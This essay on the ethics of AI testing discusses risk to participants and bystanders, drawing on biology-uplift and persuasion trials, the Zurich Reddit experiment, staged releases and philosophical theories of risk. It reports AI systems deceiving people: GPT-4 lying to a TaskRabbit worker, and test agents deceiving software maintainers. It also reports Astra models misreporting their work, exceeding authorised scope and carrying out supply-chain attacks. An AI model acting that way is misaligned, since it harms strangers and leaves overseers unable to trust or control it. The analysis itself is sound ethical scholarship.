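Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a trial of those skills. In summer 2025, they paid 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to attend 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

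The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%).

The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Some other results favour the models. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, although chance could explain that gap. The group with models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks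 afterwards, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with models would finish. The trial corrected that belief, which written tests had encouraged. But it used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help beginners more.

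Such a trial could teach its participants to make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing harmless materials and tasks that did not combine into one working procedure. The participants grew cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, used a harmless strain of bacteria, and produced a virus that does not cause disease. They had safety training first and could use the models only on the study's devices during sessions. An ethics board approved the plan, and everyone gave written consent and could leave and still be paid for the time they had spent. Specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the danger of publishing the results before authorising publication.

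The trial used no dangerous virus, which protected the laboratory's neighbours as well as the participants. Some risk remains because the participants kept whatever skills they learned and could misuse them. They can't consent to that risk on behalf of the people who might be harmed. The risk is probably small here, because few participants completed the sequence and the separate techniques have many ordinary uses. It would be larger in a trial that taught a complete and dangerous procedure.

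### Testing persuasion with people who agreed

Persuasion tests need people to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a non-political chat.

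| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Much of the AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', it did no better than the coached debaters.

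In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

The participants gave informed consent, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Telling them could have changed the result. This is a fairly mild form of concealment, because the participants knew they were in a study and could end a conversation after the second exchange. An ethics committee at Oxford and a review board at UK AISI approved the research. Each institution employed some of the researchers, and UK AISI also funded the work.

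A less obvious risk is that participants might leave believing something false. They were poor at noticing inaccurate claims, which were about as persuasive as accurate ones. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, they found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This fading doesn't replace correcting false claims, but it suggests that the lasting harm to most participants was small.

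The participants had signed up for paid surveys, and their policy discussions typically lasted 14 minutes. A campaign could struggle to get that much attention from the public. A group at the University of Zurich tested AI on people without their knowledge, to find out how it affects those who have not signed up for a study.

### The Reddit experiment

The Zurich group ran its experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where almost four million users post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The group's accounts left AI-written comments on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025, according to its own summary of the experiment, *Can AI Change Your View?* For some comments, a model first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

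The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the experiment's accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The researchers had also falsely told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

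Users of the forum award a symbol called a delta to a comment that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that between 9% and 18% of the AI comments earned one, depending on the method, compared with about 3% of comments by people. The researchers had dropped every post that later disappeared, which left 478 of the 1,061 posts. If users were more likely to delete a post after an unpersuasive discussion, dropping those posts would have made the AI look more persuasive than it was. A delta also doesn't show whether the user still held the new view a week later.

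The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the study unworkable, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They added in their summary that paid participants know they are being observed and may behave differently. A researcher read every comment before it was posted, and the people who received the comments had asked for arguments against their views. The university called the risks minimal and the findings important.

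The researchers had a reasonable argument about realism, but the users had invited arguments from people, under rules that banned undisclosed AI. The study could also harm people who never received a comment. Retraction Watch quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members suspected one another of being bots.

The group had other options. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. The moderators say they have helped researchers who asked beforehand, and the moderators could have asked members to accept some unidentified AI comments for a period. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that people can agree to a study without knowing which partner is a machine. Their follow-up weakens the complaint about paid participants, because an effect that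 lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

An ethics committee reviewed the Zurich experiment in advance. The researchers described the study as approved in their summary, but the university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. The committee's decisions were not legally binding. After the complaints, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the university also promised stricter reviews that would involve consulting online communities first.

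### Why consent and review miss bystanders

Informed consent means that a person learns what a study involves, including its risks, and freely agrees to take part. In ethics review, a committee examines the plan before the study begins. This review exists partly because many participants don't fully understand the risks they accept. Consent is still necessary, because a committee can't decide on someone's behalf which risks are worth taking.

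Bystanders often have neither protection. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that US federal research rules mention only the duty to minimise risks to research subjects. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (Steel, 2026) adds that US rules set no specific limit on risk to non-participants and do not require their consent.

Part of the reason is practical. Researchers know who their participants are before a study starts, but Anthropic could not have asked the owners of the 15 systems that ran its model's malicious package, because nobody could have known in advance who they would be.

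Requiring consent from everyone who might be affected would make nearly all research impossible. Steel points out that even an ordinary clinical trial makes traffic and parking slightly worse for its neighbours, so under this rule any one of them could stop it. Two people could also veto opposite choices. He imagines that driving slightly endangers a pedestrian, while staying at home slightly endangers the neighbour below, whose ceiling might collapse. If both refuse, he may neither drive nor stay at home.

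Steel thinks the community as a whole should set the rules, and that in a democracy it already does so through law. On this view, a researcher who follows the law has the community's permission. This is a reasonable answer for established kinds of medical research, but it is less convincing for a new kind of AI test. Lawmakers may never have considered such a test, so the lack of a law against it is weak evidence of what the public would accept.

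### The Zika trial that did not go ahead

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, often to test a vaccine. During the Zika outbreak of 2016, scientists proposed such a trial in the United States. An infected volunteer could have passed the virus to a sexual partner, an unborn child or a mosquito, and scientists still knew little about how else it might spread.

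The US National Institutes of Health asked an expert panel, chaired by the bioethicist Seema Shah, to consider the plan. The panel concluded that a trial could be justified in principle but not at that time, according to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Researchers were already preparing field trials of vaccines, and it was unclear whether infecting volunteers would speed up vaccine development enough to justify the risk. The panel also required the risk to bystanders to be close to zero, because they generally could not know about it, protect themselves from it or consent to it.

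Panel members drew on the experience to make a wider argument in the journal *Science*. In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) say that existing rules deal poorly with risks to bystanders. Shah said in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* that "no one is on the hook" for these risks. American ethics committees are meant to protect research subjects, so nobody may be responsible for a danger to someone else.

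The group proposed that agencies that fund research should screen it for substantial risks to bystanders who can't protect themselves, and for contentious risks combined with a benefit to society that depends heavily on circumstances. Proposals with these features would go to a small panel drawn from a national list of ethicists, scientists, clinicians, policy experts and patient representatives. The panel would judge whether the study was worthwhile and what precautions it needed, then publish its opinion.

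UK AISI's test with open internet access would probably have shown the first warning sign, because the maintainers of an open-source project could not have known that an agent in a test might try to deceive them. A reviewer could then have asked whether a simulation would answer the question, just as the Zika panel asked the same about the vaccine trials already on the way.

Anthropic's tests would have been harder for reviewers to catch, because the company would have told them that the machines were offline. In its proposal, the group also assumes that the funder is somewhat independent of the work, but AI developers pay for many of their own tests.

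Researchers running challenge trials can shift a burden from bystanders to people who have agreed to it by keeping infected volunteers in a hotel or clinic until they are no longer contagious. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* explains that strict isolation and biosafety can bring the risk to others close to zero, but that they place a significant burden on the volunteers. Researchers can tell the volunteers about that burden, pay them for it and let them refuse it. AI testers can follow the same principle by accepting slower, more expensive tests themselves before they ask strangers to accept more danger.

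### Releasing a model in stages

Some harms appear only after many people have used a model for ordinary purposes. A staged release is a test on the public that can reveal such harms while the number of users is still small.

Suppose a flaw will seriously harm one user in every 10,000. A first stage with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A stage with 30,000 users has about a 95% chance, but on average three of them will be harmed. Releasing the model to ten million people at once would harm about 1,000. A staged release could therefore spare hundreds of people, but it reveals the flaw by letting a few users be harmed.

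The calculation assumes that someone notices the harm and connects it to the model. That is less likely if the victim is not a user. A person who receives a fraudulent message may never learn that AI wrote it. Early users may also be unrepresentative of later ones. If the first stage admits only software companies, testers will learn little about how the model responds to a distressed teenager.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) sets out 16 conditions for introducing a new technology responsibly. He starts from principles of medical research ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. He does not require consent from every person affected, because a developer can't identify them all, and one refusal could block a large benefit to everyone else. Informed consent is also difficult to obtain because the developer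 may not know the risks.

Several of his conditions apply readily to a staged release of an AI model:

| Condition | What it could mean for a staged release |
|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | The developer has already run the closed tests that could answer the question |
| The developer scales up deliberately | Staff review what happened at one stage before admitting more users |
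| Someone monitors the risks while protecting privacy | The developer looks for harm to non-users as well as users, without collecting more personal data than it needs |
| The developer is able and willing to stop | The model stays on servers that the developer controls |
| People know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw | Users learn that the model is on trial, can report problems, and can return to an older one |
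| Vulnerable people have extra protection or particularly benefit | Early stages exclude children unless the product has special safeguards for them |
| Harm is reversible or victims receive compensation | The developer sets aside money before the release and gives outsiders a way to make a claim |

A developer that hosts its own model can meet the condition about stopping if it is willing to lose customers. Letting people download the model makes this impossible, because the developer can't recall the copies. It would then need stronger evidence of safety before the first download, since there may be no useful second stage.

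The right to withdraw also has limits. A user can close the program, but someone who deals with that user may not know there is anything to withdraw from. Van de Poel's framework includes other conditions that give these people some protection, such as approval by democratically legitimate bodies and a fair distribution of risks and benefits. Few private companies could meet the approval condition by deciding for themselves that the release is worthwhile.

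Van de Poel treats each of the 16 conditions as a duty that a stronger moral reason can override. This makes the framework flexible enough for an emergency, but it also lets a developer argue that its own release is an exception. A developer should therefore have to explain in advance which conditions it can't meet and what it is doing instead.

The conditions can also be used to judge a test inside a laboratory. UK AISI's test with internet access fell short on monitoring, and the strangers its agent contacted had no chance to learn about the test or withdraw. The trial by Hong and colleagues met the conditions much better because its participants knew what they were joining and the dangerous materials were absent.

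### Is every new product an experiment on its users?

Someone might object that this argument would also apply to ordinary products. The maker of any new phone or kitchen appliance learns from what happens to customers. If every such sale were an experiment that needed review and consent, hardly anyone could sell anything. And if a phone maker has no such duties, it seems unfair to impose them on an AI developer.

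Whether a product launch counts as an experiment settles very little about what people are owed, because an uncontrolled release may expose them to the same danger as a controlled one while teaching the developer less. One argument that a launch isn't an experiment is that the developer can't change one thing while holding everything else constant, as a chemist might. According to *Editors' Overview*, which introduces a collection of essays on experiments and new technologies, the philosopher Kroes argues that scientific control loses its usual meaning when technology and society interact.

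Van de Poel gives a better reply by calling a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. A new bridge of a familiar design is therefore not experimental, even though nobody has driven across it. Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, was experimental when it arrived. A technology can be more or less experimental, and it can be familiar in one respect but not in another. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for decades, but they have no experience of storing the waste for 10,000 years.

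On this view, a minor update to a familiar AI model may need only ordinary product testing. A model that can do something no earlier model could is more like Google Glass, because people can learn little about the new danger from their experience with older versions. The duties should grow as less is known about the danger and as the possible harm gets larger. They should also be greater when the danger falls on people who never chose the product, unlike a customer who buys an unfamiliar kitchen appliance.

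Even a user's choice may not be fully free. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to technology that employers introduce. An employee may have to use an AI system to keep her job, so her employer's agreement with the developer is a poor substitute for her own consent. She should at least know that the system is new, be able to report harm without being punished, and be able to ask for a person to check its decisions about her.

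## May a developer put strangers at risk for the sake of a test?

Neither consent nor ethics review protects most of the people an AI test might harm by accident. A developer who puts them at risk therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on their agreement. The usual justification is that the test is necessary, because releasing a model untested would put far more people at risk.

### When a test lowers total risk

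Suppose a developer will release a model unless a test gives it a reason to change its plans. Let *h* be the expected harm of the test to outsiders, which is each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Let *q* be the chance that the result leads to a better decision, such as adding safeguards or cancelling the release, and let *L* be the harm that the better decision avoids. The test lowers total risk if

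*h* < *q* × *L*

If a test had a 10% chance of preventing 100 units of harm, to use invented numbers, its expected benefit would be 0.10 × 100, or 10 units. The test would leave people worse off overall if its own expected harm were more than 10 units.

A developer should compare a risky test with safer tests, as well as with no test at all. Suppose a sealed test would yield 9 units of benefit with negligible risk to outsiders, while a version with open internet access would yield 10 but do 3 units of expected harm. The open version looks worthwhile compared with no test, since 10 is more than 3. But compared with the sealed test, it adds only 1 unit of benefit for 3 units of expected harm, so the developer should run the sealed test.

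If no possible result would change a decision, *q* is zero and the test justifies no risk, however interesting it is. A developer that claims a risky test is necessary should therefore write down beforehand which results would change which decisions. Extra runs need the same scrutiny. UK AISI ran one challenge 122 times, and if 40 runs would have answered the institute's question, the other 82 added risk with hardly any benefit.

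A test result can also be misleading. If the test in the example has a 2% chance of wrongly reassuring a developer who would otherwise have been cautious, and the mistake causes 100 units of harm, the benefit falls from 10 units to 8. Sealed tests are prone to this error because an agent may fail only because it lacks a tool.

*L* is also easy to exaggerate. Developers normally release a model with filters and monitoring, so the right comparison is with a protected release. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes, from tests it ran after the Hugging Face attack, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented it. Anthropic made a similar claim about its own incidents. If the companies are right, outsiders were in more danger of this kind from the tests than from ordinary customers. The argument for testing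 without safeguards then depends on the danger from skilled attackers and thieves, which *L* should include.

### Tests that changed a release

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in an upcoming model called Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It slowed the release and ran more tests. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

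OpenAI therefore planned to give Astra's strongest hacking features only to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions. These measures have drawbacks that reduce the net benefit of the tests. Fried reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, and that the limits will prevent some agencies and businesses from using Astra to find their own weaknesses.

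Later that month, OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with anyone. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour when making its decision.

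Test results can evidently change what a developer does. But we can't estimate *q* from two cases, because companies seldom announce the tests that changed nothing. OpenAI also had a second reason to be careful with Astra. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's early results as grounds for stronger safeguards. OpenAI learned a good deal from the attack, but a developer can't count the lessons of an accident as the benefit that justified running the test.

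These decisions also don't show that testers have to expose outsiders to risk. A sealed test can reveal that a model exceeds its authority or lies about its work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in UK AISI's simulations, with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of attempts. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which was tested on a smaller set. Astra sometimes completed the attack after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. It also invented identities to deceive simulated developers, much as an agent in the institute's July test had deceived real ones.

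The institute cautioned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. An open test might remove some of that doubt, but a tester who wants to run one should have to show that removing it is worth the added danger.

### The 2023 argument over GPT-4

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) examined whether the model could act on its own. ARC's testing team, which later became METR, put GPT-4 in a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The team wanted to know whether the model, given a little money and a cloud computer, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust.

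Beth Barnes, who led the team, said in Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4* that the team chose its tasks by imagining the easiest way for a model to take control and picking out the hardest steps. When the model failed, the team considered whether slightly different tools would have helped, supplied them and tried again.

One obstacle was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. GPT-4 got help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, with an ARC employee passing messages between them. The worker asked whether they were dealing with a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and claimed to have poor eyesight. The worker did not know that the exchange was a test.

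Critics thought it reckless to put a new model with unknown abilities in contact with an unsuspecting person. They pointed out that the team was using ordinary cloud servers, and they doubted that an employee relaying messages would recognise a plan made by a system cleverer than he was. They also feared that testers would repeat the procedure with stronger models. Defenders replied that OpenAI's staff and some customers had already used GPT-4 under looser supervision and that its public release was weeks away. They argued that a model able to manipulate ARC's staff into helping it escape would already have had easier opportunities to do so.

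The defenders had the better argument about GPT-4 itself, because the model was so limited and so close to release that the test can have added very little risk. But the test didn't need a stranger, since a colleague or a paid volunteer could have played the worker. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* describes a later set of tests in which ARC's team took that approach. Staff had instructions to stop a run if the agent was about to deal with someone who had not consented, and to simulate that person's replies. A supervisor also approved every action the agent took while browsing the web.

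Publishing a description of a test can create a different risk, so the expected harm *h* should include what other people do with that description. The creator of Auto-GPT, a program that turned GPT-4 into an agent, said that a published description of ARC's tests had inspired him. ARC Evals thought a similar program would soon have appeared anyway, but it withheld its full transcripts because some reviewers were worried.

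The critics' fear about precedent looks better founded in hindsight. ARC Evals considered its agents too weak to evade a human supervisor and expected tests like its own to show when that changed. Such a warning helps only if testers reconsider their precautions as models improve, and UK AISI was too slow to do so.

### Who created the danger?

The main objection to the necessity argument is that a developer chooses whether to release its model, whereas the defenders of the GPT-4 test treated the release as settled. A man who fills his flat with unstable chemicals can't justify a hazardous experiment on them by saying that the building will be safer once he knows how they behave, because he didn't have to keep them there. Likewise, a developer should compare a test with all its alternatives, including not building the model or stopping work on it.

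The earlier example gives these figures, if a test that reveals the danger also prevents it:

| What the developer does | Expected harm from the test | Expected harm from the release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model untested | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Runs an open test before release | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Runs a sealed test before release | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Never builds the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The open test does 7 units less harm than an untested release and 3 units more than never building the model. A developer that mentions only the first figure leaves out the comparison its critics care about. The table omits the model's benefits, which a developer may fairly weigh against the harm. But many of those benefits go to customers and shareholders, who may not include the company that an agent attacks.

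OpenAI partly accepts the wider comparison. Its *Preparedness Framework* applies the rule on developing Critical models even if the company has no plans to release them. This makes sense only if building and testing a model can endanger people without a release.

Developers often reply that if a careful company stops, a rival will build an equally dangerous model with fewer tests, and outsiders will be no safer. Competition does affect how developers behave. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited it, along with safety, as a reason for withholding the model's size, hardware and training method.

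Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much of the danger rivals would replace. Suppose one company's model adds 10 units of expected harm. If the company stops and its rivals take its place and add 8, expected harm still falls by 2 units. If the rivals are less careful and add 12, stopping increases the harm. The company has an interest in believing the higher figure, so it should publish its reasons for any estimate it relies on.

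Another problem with the reply is that every developer can make it about all the others, so each continues with work that it says it would rather slow down. This is a reason for the companies to agree on limits, and Rai reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both joined calls for a slower pace in September 2026. OpenAI has meanwhile delayed one model, shelved another and paused some of its training. A leading developer can evidently tolerate delays of weeks or months, although that doesn't show it could stop for years.

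Even if competition justifies building a model, it doesn't justify testing it on the open internet when a sealed test would do. A developer's strongest objection would be that the sealed test takes longer, and saving a few days is a poor reason to endanger strangers.

Once the model exists, testing it may be the right thing to do even if building it was wrong. The developer would still be at fault for making the test necessary. Similarly, someone who carelessly starts a fire may have to break down a neighbour's fence to put it out. She is right to break it, but she is still to blame for the fire and should pay for the fence.

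UK AISI did not build the models it tests and cannot withdraw them, so it has fewer options than a developer. If, like a developer, it must compare a test with every other option it has, the necessity argument is a better fit for the institute. But the institute can still choose between an open test and a sealed one.

### May some people bear a risk for the benefit of others?

The formula adds up harm across everyone, but the company whose records an agent destroys may not be one that the test later protects. Philosophers disagree about when it is acceptable to risk harming some in order to protect others. An invented case, similar to those of 2026, shows how their theories differ.

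An institute wants to learn how an agent attacks small companies through the software they install. No sealed test would show this, so the institute gives the agent internet access. There is a 1% chance that the agent will destroy one company's records. Any of 100,000 companies is equally likely to be the victim, so each has a one in 10 million chance of losing its records. There is also a 10% chance that the results will lead the developer to fix a flaw that would otherwise destroy the records of 100 of these companies. On average, the test destroys the records of 0.01 companies and saves those of 10, so by the formula its benefit is a thousand times its harm.

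### Rights and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick held that people's rights limit what others may do to them, even for a larger total benefit. On this view, the institute could not deliberately destroy one company's records to save those of ten others. But the institute only creates a small chance of destroying them, and Nozick saw that such risks are a problem for any theory of strict rights. If a guaranteed loss violates the company's rights, it is unclear whether a one-in-10-million chance of that loss does too, or at what probability a violation begins.

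If companies had a right against all risk, ordinary activities would be forbidden, including driving past a pedestrian, as in the earlier example. A right against only risks above a certain size would allow those activities, but a tester could stay under the limit by dividing its work into many small tests. If developers and institutes ran 10,000 tests like the example test each year, each company would face a yearly chance of about one in 1,000 of losing its records, and about 100 companies would lose theirs. Any limit therefore has to cover a whole programme of tests.

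Nozick also considered permitting risky acts if the person responsible compensates anyone who is harmed, but he saw problems with this too. People may live in fear of a loss even if they expect to be paid for it, and a payment that only restores the victim's position leaves all the gain with whoever took the risk. The institute would also have to find its victims, because a business can't claim compensation for a test it doesn't know about. Two organisations that Anthropic's models had entered noticed nothing until the company told them.

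Compensation is therefore a sensible condition for the institute's test, but it isn't enough to justify the test. If it were, a rich developer could buy permission to run a dangerous and useless test.

### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson presumes that nobody may expose another person to risk, then looks for conditions that override this presumption. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposed that an exposure is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving is a plausible example, since drivers endanger one another and each gains the freedom to drive.

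On the figures above, the test seems well worth the risk for the companies. It exposes each company to a one-in-10-million chance of losing its records, but lowers its chance of losing them to the flaw by one in 10,000.

The exchange is less fair than it looks from the figures, because AI developers' experiments put small companies at risk, and those companies impose no similar risk in return. The danger is also unlikely to be spread evenly. People who maintain open-source software, often without pay, would face more of it than an average company, because their software is an obvious route into many other systems. A developer could make the exchange fairer by giving these maintainers something in return, such as free help from its models in finding flaws in their code.

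A company could also object that it needs protection from the flaw only because someone built the model. If Hansson's "system" includes building and selling AI models, a developer has to show that the whole system works to the company's advantage, which is much harder than showing that one test does.

### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists ask whether a tester could justify the test to each person affected. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People's objections count one at a time, so a thousand customers who each save a minute can't outweigh one person who loses a hand.

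Contractualists disagree about whether to measure people's objections to a risk before or after the outcome. On the *ex ante* view, which measures them beforehand, a small chance of a grave loss gives someone only a weak objection. James Lenman's *Contractualism and Risk Imposition* (2008) discusses why people might accept a risk of a harm that they would refuse to have inflicted on them directly. Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), the fullest defence of the *ex ante* view, describes a hypothetical choice between two vaccines. One saves every child but leaves each with a disability, while the other fully protects almost all of them but fails a few at random. The second vaccine may give every child better prospects, even though some children will die.

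On this view, the institute's test is easily justified, because before it begins each company has a stronger objection to leaving the flaw in place than to running the test.

Other contractualists think the *ex ante* view permits too much. Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that it has far-reaching consequences that many contractualists would find very hard to accept. Suppose doctors could save thousands of people by performing a fatal experiment on one person chosen at random. Before the draw, the plan improves everyone's chances of survival, but carrying it out would plainly be wrong.

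Frick answered this kind of case by requiring that a plan be justifiable at every stage. After the draw, the doctors know whom they are about to kill, and that person has an overwhelming objection. Testers can apply the same rule. Once a monitor shows an agent attacking a particular company, that company's chance of harm is no longer one in 10 million, and staff can't justify continuing the run by citing the odds when it started.

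The fictional target in Anthropic's test shared its name with a real website. Someone who did not know about the match might have thought the risk to any particular company was almost zero, but the danger was concentrated on one company from the start. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer distinguishes objective risk from risk based on what someone knows, and argues that only objective risk should weaken a person's objection. On his view, the company had a strong objection all along. Although testers can't act on facts that nobody could discover, they can look up a name before using it.

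The *ex ante* view also makes compensation hard to justify. If the test was justifiable to every company beforehand, it is hard to explain why the one that loses its records has any claim afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* makes this criticism of the view in general. The article concerns routine risks, whereas Frick discussed large, one-off ones. Developers test models constantly, so the criticism applies especially to them. This seems a serious defect in the view, because the unlucky company has lost its records for the benefit of all the others.

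On the *ex post* view, people's objections depend on the harm they end up suffering, however unlikely it was. This easily explains the victim's claim, but it seems to prohibit too much. It would seem to rule out delivery vans, for example, because they will eventually kill someone and no customer's late parcel is as bad as a death. Holm, in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, accepts that the view appears to forbid many valuable activities but still defends it as a live option.

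The *ex post* view need not forbid the institute's test. A company may lose its records whether or not the test goes ahead, so the objections to running the test and to not running it are equally serious. A contractualist who uses numbers to break ties can then favor the test, because the expected loss is much larger without it.

The answer changes if the test would only help the developer make its product slightly faster. A company might lose its records so that many customers could each save a few seconds, and on the *ex post* view no number of customers could justify that loss. The *ex ante* view could still permit the test, because each company might accept a tiny risk for a small convenience. Testers have good reason to follow the stricter *ex post* view, since most of the companies never asked for the convenience and the developer can look for ways to speed up its product in a sealed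 test. Calling the test a safety test should not make it easier to justify if its real purpose is to improve the product.

### Does a risk that causes no injury wrong anyone?

In 99 cases out of 100, the institute's test would destroy nobody's records. Some philosophers think that the companies would still have a complaint.

Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposure to risk is itself a harm. People have an interest in being safe, and someone whose chance of disaster rises is worse off in that respect even if no disaster follows. This would explain why people pay to reduce risks that will probably never injure them. But it is hard to say what a company has lost if it suffers no damage and never hears of the test, since it has the same records, customers and income it would have had anyway.

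John Oberdiek, whose books include *Imposing Risk* (2017), gives a different account, in which risk reduces people's autonomy by closing off safe options. If someone hides traps in a field, you can no longer walk across it safely, even if your path happens to miss them. While Claude Mythos 5's malicious package was on PyPI, anyone looking for software there faced a similar hidden danger, and many avoided it only by luck.

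Oberdiek's account explains how people can have a complaint without being injured or even knowing about the danger. It is less convincing for very small risks. Most people would still cross a field with one trap in every 10 million steps. If the complaint is about lost safety, it should shrink along with the risk, and each company in the invented case would have hardly any complaint.

The people whom UK AISI's agents deceived in July have a simpler complaint, because they were actually lied to and their time was wasted. Explaining why that was wrong doesn't require a theory of risk.

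Even if Finkelstein and Oberdiek are both mistaken, a tester can act wrongly without injuring anyone. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting a pedestrian has driven recklessly, whether or not the people she passed have a complaint against her.

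## How far does the duty to reduce the remaining risk go?

A justified test can still be more dangerous than it needs to be. The institute in the invented case could probably have added a second monitor or run its agent fewer times, and either step would have made the 100,000 companies slightly safer. But precautions take time and money, and a tester who kept adding them would never run the test. In the 1940s, an English court set a standard for when a coal mine owner had taken enough precautions, and an American court set one for a barge owner. Regulators and lawyers still use both standards.

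### As low as reasonably practicable

The English standard comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to remove it. Owners may leave out a precaution only if they can show "a gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Safety professionals call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

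The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, tells its inspectors how to apply the test. It has no fixed ratio of cost to benefit at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but it thinks the ratio should rise with the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two clear-cut examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

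The cost of a precaution includes lost production as well as equipment, but the organisation's ability to pay doesn't count. A small AI company therefore couldn't justify running a more dangerous test than OpenAI by pointing to its smaller budget. Any savings from the precaution reduce its cost. For example, UK AISI has released a tool that ends a test once the results are precise enough. Leaving out needless runs saves money and reduces risk, so under ALARP a tester would have no excuse for keeping them.

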